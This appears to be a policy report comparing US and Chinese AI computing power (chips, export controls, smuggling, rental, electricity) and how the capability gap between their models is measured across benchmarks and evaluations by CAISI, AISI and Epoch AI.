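| Chips located in each country | 11 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
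| Chips used by each country's companies | 8.1 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's using only Chinese HBM, 2026 | Nearly 200 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| New compute in 2026 with no American exports or smuggling to China | 31 to 1 | Institute for Progress |

The yearly ratios are useful for judging where the gap is heading, but they exaggerate its current size because Chinese companies still have the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years. The ratios of 8.1 to 1 by user and 10 to 1 by developer are the best figures for comparing how much research and training each side can do now. Bandwidth is more relevant to how many customers each side can serve.

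### Legal imports and the H200

American export rules have changed often, so China's stock of chips is a mix of those that were legal at different times. The US government barred exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip designed to comply with the new limits. In December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own chips. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July, and then China restricted imports of the chip.

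In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. According to the Institute for Progress, the chip's performance is almost ten times the normal limit for exports. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it is better for answering users' requests. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that the sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term.

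The Institute for Progress pointed out that the sales would also leave American companies with fewer chips. Manufacturing capacity and memory were so scarce in 2026 that some customers offered double the normal price. Because about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, an H200 made for China would probably use capacity and memory that would otherwise have gone into a chip for an American customer.

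But few H200s seem to have reached China. Around June, the ten companies with approval had still received none because Beijing had told them to hold off, according to a reader's comment on the Asia Society's website. This is weak evidence, but it fits the Chinese government's policy of limiting imports to protect its own chipmakers. By November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described only two ways to get Nvidia compute, renting it abroad or buying weaker cards that comply with the rules, and both were running short.

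### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed outside China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's total. Nobody has measured the actual amount. King's figure is well above the 36 per cent implied by Pilz and Khan's ratios, though the 36 per cent would rise if it took into account American companies' own use of chips abroad.

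Washington became more interested in Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent the chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict the practice. The bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

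Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China more than 12 million TPP of compute. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek has. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them.

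The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Stan also notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could matter to ByteDance, which needs a lot of chips to choose videos for TikTok users, though the exemption doesn't cover training Doubao.

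Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Most rented compute may therefore still be available to Chinese companies at the end of 2026, but a count made in March 2027 could be quite different.

The market began to react within days. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, after rising for most of the previous year. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange that published the prices, said that Asian data centres selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity and were looking for American customers. Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule.

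A 7 per cent fall is small, and Jain's business depends on data centres needing new customers. New orders of B300s were still taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there was no general glut. But according to Downing, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their use must be non-Chinese, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is pessimistic about Chinese developers' prospects. If the rule holds, the ratio by user should move closer to the ratio by location.

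### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. The Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they need the same scarce memory as Huawei.

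Epoch reached 1.5 million by adding up Huawei's sources of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about a sixth of the chips have Chinese HBM. Before the December 2024 controls, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly but from a very low base.

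Huawei worked around part of the shortage by building half of its 2026 chips without HBM. These chips, called the 950PR, read from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half as fast as the older 910C. Huawei intends them for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic. It saves the HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing the answers. Counting chips by processing speed makes Huawei's output look more useful than it is, because the 950PR and 950DT are equally fast by that measure.

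The Institute for Progress figures that Feith cites for Huawei in 2026 are much lower than Epoch's, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch's figure converts to between 260,000 and 390,000. Even the highest estimate is less than 6% of the 6.89 million that the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce.

More memory would not bring Huawei level with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. By then Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would have fallen from 73 times to 11 times, but its chips would provide nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Epoch also tested a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei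 smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, and Huawei's output still reached only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China at the time. Most of that arrived in 2025, for which the median estimate is 480,000, compared with 159,000 for 2024.

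The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from public allegations about missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases to give a median of 530,000. The second starts from the size of the resale market inside China and gives 700,000. The two results roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on press investigations and neither is precise. Epoch thinks investigators could have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the smuggling, and this uncertainty alone could change the total eightfold.

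Earlier estimates were somewhat lower, with similarly wide ranges. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It built on an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so the two are not independent. Epoch used part of the same work for its resale calculation.

Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million in total. If 75 per cent of those were in the United States, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the American total was about 16.5 million. Adding Epoch's lowest figure for smuggled chips to China's total gives an American advantage of 11 to 1, and adding the highest gives 6 to 1. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could therefore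 explain much of the disagreement among published ratios.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the Center for a New American Security's estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast covered chips China would buy, make or smuggle, but not those it would rent. Grunewald expected about 60 per cent to be legally imported H200s and about 25 per cent to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

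| Source | Grunewald's forecast, in B300-equivalents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | About 190,000 | Probably far fewer |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 80,000 | 260,000–390,000 from Epoch AI; 62,000–160,000 from the Institute for Progress |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | About 50,000 | No figure for 2026; Epoch's median for smuggling in 2025 converts to about 210,000 |

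Grunewald was probably wrong about the H200, because the forecast assumed that Chinese companies would buy the chips Washington let them buy, but Beijing had other priorities. Grunewald's Huawei forecast looks about right if the Institute for Progress is correct and much too low if Epoch is. Grunewald correctly identified memory as the bottleneck, but Epoch's higher figure depends partly on the 750,000 chips that Huawei made without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

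Grunewald's total may still be roughly right. If Epoch's estimate for Huawei is close, Huawei alone supplied about as much compute as Grunewald expected from all sources combined. In that case, much of China's compute is harder to use for training than the H200s would have been.

### Whether Chinese laboratories train on Chinese chips

Some Chinese companies train AI models on Chinese chips, but the leading ones still depend mainly on Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, name Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that depend on Nvidia. Meituan is the main exception so far, having trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that a large Chinese company can train a competitive model without Nvidia, but not that it can do so as cheaply or as fast as with Nvidia chips.

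DeepSeek had a worse experience when it tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI writes that they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Training is difficult because thousands of chips have to work on the same model and keep exchanging results, and they sit idle if the connections or the software are slow. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which the leading laboratories have used and helped improve for years. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 at full speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a system due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192. But distant chips in the larger system have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows the chips.

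Chinese chips can help a company with training even if it doesn't train on them, because moving customers' requests to Huawei chips frees its Nvidia chips for research. Counting only the chips used in training would miss this benefit.

### Whether electricity limits either side

Electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese laboratories at their present size. A B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the 650,000 B300-equivalents of the top five Chinese developers would need about 1.3 gigawatts. Their actual mixture of older and Chinese chips uses more power for the same work. Even if it used three times as much, the total would be about 0.2 per cent of the generating capacity China has added since 2020, so China has the power to run inefficient chips if it can get enough of them.

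The same calculation gives about 14 gigawatts for the top five American developers, or 7 per cent of what the United States has added since 2020. This is a much bigger demand on the grid, concentrated in a few places. New power stations and grid connections can take years, while a new model generation takes months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group (2026), counts energy among the critical inputs to AI and includes gas turbine makers in its comparison of the two countries.

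A lack of electricity can delay American data centres, but it has not prevented the United States from building a large lead in computing power. Chips are also scarce in the United States, with waits of up to 40 weeks for new B300s, so a company that solved its power problem would still have to wait for chips. If chips became plentiful in both countries, China's surplus of electricity would matter much more. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think that democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead on infrastructure.

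### What disclosure would settle the count

The most useful disclosure would be each laboratory's count of the chips it was using on a given date, broken down by chip model and including rented chips. Analysts could then skip most of the steps above. They could calculate processing speed and bandwidth from the chips' specifications, and would no longer need to guess how a country's chips are divided among its companies.

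Outsiders would have a fuller count if cloud companies reported how much compute they sell to customers from each country. The monthly reports under the new American rule should give Washington some information about where advanced chips are going, but the public may never see them. For Huawei, the most useful figure would be how much HBM it gets from each source. Chinese records of H200 deliveries would show how far Beijing's restrictions went.

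The scale of smuggling would remain uncertain, since a company with illegally imported chips has good reason to leave them out of any published total. Audited accounts won't show it either, because they report spending and the value of equipment, not the number of chips.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how much compute goes into research. ByteDance has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek but also has far more users to serve. DeepSeek has said that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Laboratories could publish a similar figure for everything they ran in a year, including experiments and failed runs, and give the type of chip. Outsiders would learn more about the race for better models from ten such figures, one from each developer in Pilz and Khan's comparison, than from any estimate of the two countries' total compute.

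## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the lag is measured

China's best models trail America's by "around 3 percent", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told the same state-run newspaper that they were two to three months behind. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated the lag at eight months, and Ahmed warned in November of a lag of up to nine.

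Estimates disagree partly because the models have changed since May, but mostly because people measure the gap differently. A percentage compares two models' test scores, while a lag in months is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. The choice of test also matters a great deal, because Chinese models do about as well as American ones on some kinds of task and much worse on others.

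### How CAISI got from test scores to eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out, meaning their questions are kept private so that developers can't train on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Its owners call the set "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen it.

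| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
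| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Partly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | CAISI's combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A simple average of the percentages would give an easy question as much credit as a hard one. CAISI instead used item response theory, a method from exam research that works out the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models:

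p = σ(θ − δ)

p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

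It then put the abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 1 to 12.5, so it solves the task about 7 per cent of the time. The differences in the table are much smaller because every benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail.

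CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by plotting the scores of 35 models against their release dates and fitting one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line is roughly eight months ahead. A direct comparison gives the same lag, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro scored about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind. V4 Pro did worst on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which were among the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

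### Why a gap of 3 per cent is hard to interpret

In CAISI's table, the percentage gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro's average score on the three mathematics benchmarks is 2 per cent lower than GPT-5.5's, while its PortBench score is more than 40 per cent lower. Both models get close to full marks in mathematics, which leaves little room for a difference between their scores.

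The 3 per cent gap reported in China Daily comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put it at 6 per cent for June. The latest fall followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. An article on ChinaTechNews.com about the June figure mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, which may be where the scores come from. The trend is good evidence that Chinese models have improved relative to American ones on whatever tests Bloomberg Intelligence used. But converting the gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests rise. A 3 per cent gap is six months if the best American score rises by half a per cent a month, but only one month if it rises by 3 per cent a month.

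The 2.7 per cent gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index has a different problem. It comes from Arena's blind votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 39 more Arena points than ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, as Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported. Arena points work like chess ratings, so the chance that a voter prefers Claude's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

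Claude would win about 56 votes in 100, a small but real advantage. The 2.7 per cent gap is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's score of a little over 1,400, and that score depends on where Arena chose to put zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent.

Arena does show that voters' preference for American models over Chinese ones has shrunk a lot. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, enough to win about 85 votes in 100. But voters mostly judge answers they can read quickly, and many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. A model that is much worse at a day-long programming project could therefore lose very few votes.

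### One model, several lags

Epoch AI has the longest record of the lag in months. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks much as CAISI does, but it estimates a difficulty for each whole benchmark and a slope for how sharply scores rise with ability. For every day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months. It was never less than four months, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

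Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out ByteDance's closed models. Open models lagged by an average of four months under a looser rule and six months under a stricter one. Under the looser rule, an open model had caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the data, so uncertain scores made the lag look shorter. Under the stricter rule, the open model's central estimate had to be higher.

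Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was below the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

The choice of index can change the measured lag even more than the choice of rule. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that gives more weight to practical work. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used both this index and Epoch's to estimate the lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's, it fell between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 (5 March), which makes it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Epoch-style score was preliminary and used some of Moonshot's own test results.

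scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability, because 58 per cent of the other index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems. Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks had a similar slant. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested advanced mathematics or long documents. When Epoch gave K3 research-level mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

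Estimates of the lag conflict even more clearly for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that it matches GPT-5.5, then less than two months old, on a set of office tasks graded by other AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as on a par with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

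CAISI found a lag of eight months for V4 Pro and then six for GLM-5.2. The second set of tests, in July, left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added a second cyber test, so the two results don't prove that the lag shrank by two months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber security. It puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models that AISI tested through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner exercises to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also measured how far the models got in attacking a simulated company network on their own. The four-to-seven-month range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, because V4 Pro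 did worse on the network than a seven-month-old American model that wasn't at the frontier when it came out.

| Chinese model | Measure | American model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
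| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, office tasks | GPT-5.5 | 2 months |
| | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Not stated | 1.2–1.6 months |
| | Epoch's index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | 4.4–5.3 months |

All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the American model that today's Chinese model matches. People often want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same steady rate. When an American company releases a much better model, the backward-looking lag doesn't change that day, because the Chinese model still matches the same older American one. The lag then grows by a day every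 day until a better Chinese model appears. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated a forward-looking lag of 11 months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from April 2026.

### Kimi K3's cyber scores

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores but does not estimate a lag in months. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious level of success on 20 tasks on average, while K3 never reached it.

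On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models had finished it in six or seven.

These results come from a small set of tests, and they compare K3 with American models whose outer layer of safeguards the companies had switched off. Customers can't normally use those versions. Scores can also vary between runs. Earlier in July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint test. But the 44-point gap between K3 and the American models is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

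### Public questions, private questions and contamination

Most benchmarks are public, so the text that developers collect from the internet to train models includes some test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and a model trained on such text can reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. Careful developers filter out pages containing test questions, but filters miss copies and translations. A developer can also overfit to a test without training on its questions, by trying several versions of a training method and keeping the one that scores best.

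If Chinese developers do more of this, or filter less carefully, their models should lag further on private tests than on public ones, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same result. The calculation sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. The data are imperfect because developers reported some of the public scores themselves and several of the private tests have partly leaked.

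CAISI's two software tests also showed a larger gap on the private benchmark. V4 Pro was seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese models did badly on two public benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. The type of task also seems to matter. Chinese models are closest to American ones on exam questions with short answers that a computer can check, and further behind when they have to carry out a long series of steps in an unfamiliar setting. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, made a similar point to China Daily, saying that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools.

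CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on the SMT mathematics test, slightly better than GPT-5, but 40 per cent on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored 74 per cent. Distillation could produce such uneven results if Chinese developers had copied American models' answers to some kinds of question more than to others.

Private tests can also favour American companies. To test a closed model, CAISI sends its questions to the company's cloud service. It tests Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never receive the questions. If an American company trained on those questions, its next model would have an unfair advantage. The contracts may forbid this, but outsiders can't check.

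Hosting is another possible source of error. To keep their questions off Chinese servers, testers often use open-weight models hosted by other cloud companies, and a small mistake in how a company runs a model can lower the model's scores. CAISI tries to avoid this by running the models itself and repeating some of the developers' published tests. It got the same GPQA-Diamond results as DeepSeek and Zhipu, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the models' low scores on other tests.

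### Objections to CAISI

CAISI isn't neutral. NIST, the US standards agency it belongs to, describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and CAISI evaluates Chinese models in response to a White House plan. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to check the evaluations for choices that could make Chinese models look weaker.

The obvious weakness of CAISI's evaluation is its reliance on private tests. DeepSeek can't check whether PortBench's tasks are sensible or its marking is fair, and when CAISI released the V4 results, it had promised a detailed description but not yet published one. A private test may also happen to suit some models better than others.

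The weighting adds to this concern. Cyber security and abstract reasoning each had only one test in the V4 evaluation, so each of those tests counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. V4 Pro did worst on these two tests and PortBench, and the three together carried about half the total weight. CAISI also estimated the model's cyber score from only a sample of the tasks.

CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones where V4 Pro did badly. This is a strong answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the tests represent general ability, since a set fixed in advance can still give too much weight to tasks that Chinese developers care less about. However, CAISI also published the results that favoured V4 Pro, and in its GLM-5.2 tests it used a special mathematics prompt from Zhipu that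 raised scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

The cost comparison in the V4 evaluation is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded every American model that was much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The filter is reasonable for comparing models of similar ability, and these two have similar combined scores, 800 and 749. But it removed the leading American models, so the comparison doesn't show customers how much money they would save by choosing the weaker V4 Pro instead.

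Others have found similar weaknesses to CAISI, which is the best reason to take its results seriously. AISI, which works for a different government, also saw Chinese models fall further behind on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis found a much wider gap once it relied more on private tests.

### Scores since September 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. For the first time, most of the score (60 per cent) came from tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

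| Test | Leading American result | Chinese open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5: 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 28% |
| Scientific research tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 34% |
| Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra: 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 45% |
| Expert questions across many subjects | Claude Opus 5.5: 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 37% |
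| General tasks in a computer terminal | Below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 67% |

K3.1 Pro came first of all the models tested on the terminal tasks, so Chinese models aren't behind everywhere. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights but had promised to do so by 4 November. The best models that people could already download, V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 on the overall index, compared with 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

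GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Its score fell because version 5 is harder, and American scores fell too. When Artificial Analysis made more of the tasks private, it also changed them, adding scientific research and more demanding programming. The growth from 3 to 12 points therefore doesn't measure contamination alone. Some of it probably comes from replacing tests on which many models did well with tests on which their scores differ more.

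The American lead in these results is mostly a lead by Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the top five models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the overall index, only four points more than K3.1 Pro. On the software test, which counts a change as successful only if the project's maintainer would accept it, Gemini scored 25.7 per cent, less than V4.1 Flash and almost the same as K3.1 Pro's 25.5 per cent (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

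Chinese models seem closest to American ones in programming. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported in September that GLM-5.3 was second only to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may explain part of the result.

GLM-5.3 also did well in cyber security. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in that field in an assessment of 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits by itself. The first model to do so was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced about four months before Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. That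 gap is the lag in reaching one milestone, and doesn't show that the two models are equally good at building exploits.

The October scores are out of date for several laboratories, because Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Zhipu's GLM-5.4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The 12-point gap in October also can't be compared with older lags, which were measured in months, unless Artificial Analysis runs the models of early 2026 through the new tests to find out which of them K3.1 Pro matches. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index to track ability over time on a single scale, which may make this comparison easier.

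### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use new, private tasks chosen before anyone sees a result, including both short questions and projects that take a skilled person days. The testers could publish each set of tasks after replacing it. Chinese developers could then check the scoring, which would answer the main objection to PortBench.

A full measure of the lag would have to include closed Chinese models. The CAISI evaluations described here all cover open-weight models, although ByteDance has the most compute of any Chinese developer and Alibaba hasn't released the weights of Qwen4-Max. Testing closed Chinese models means sending private questions to Chinese servers, just as testing Claude means sending them to American ones. The simplest way to protect the questions is to use each set once, on all the models at the same time.

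The models would also need comparable budgets. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, for about $1. Depending on the setting, the best American model is either 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro's 46 or 11 points behind it. Limiting tokens instead can be unfair to some Chinese models, which write a lot of cheap tokens to reach an answer. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on an earlier version of the index, compared with 24,000 for MiniMax-M3. It would be most informative to plot each model's score against the money spent.

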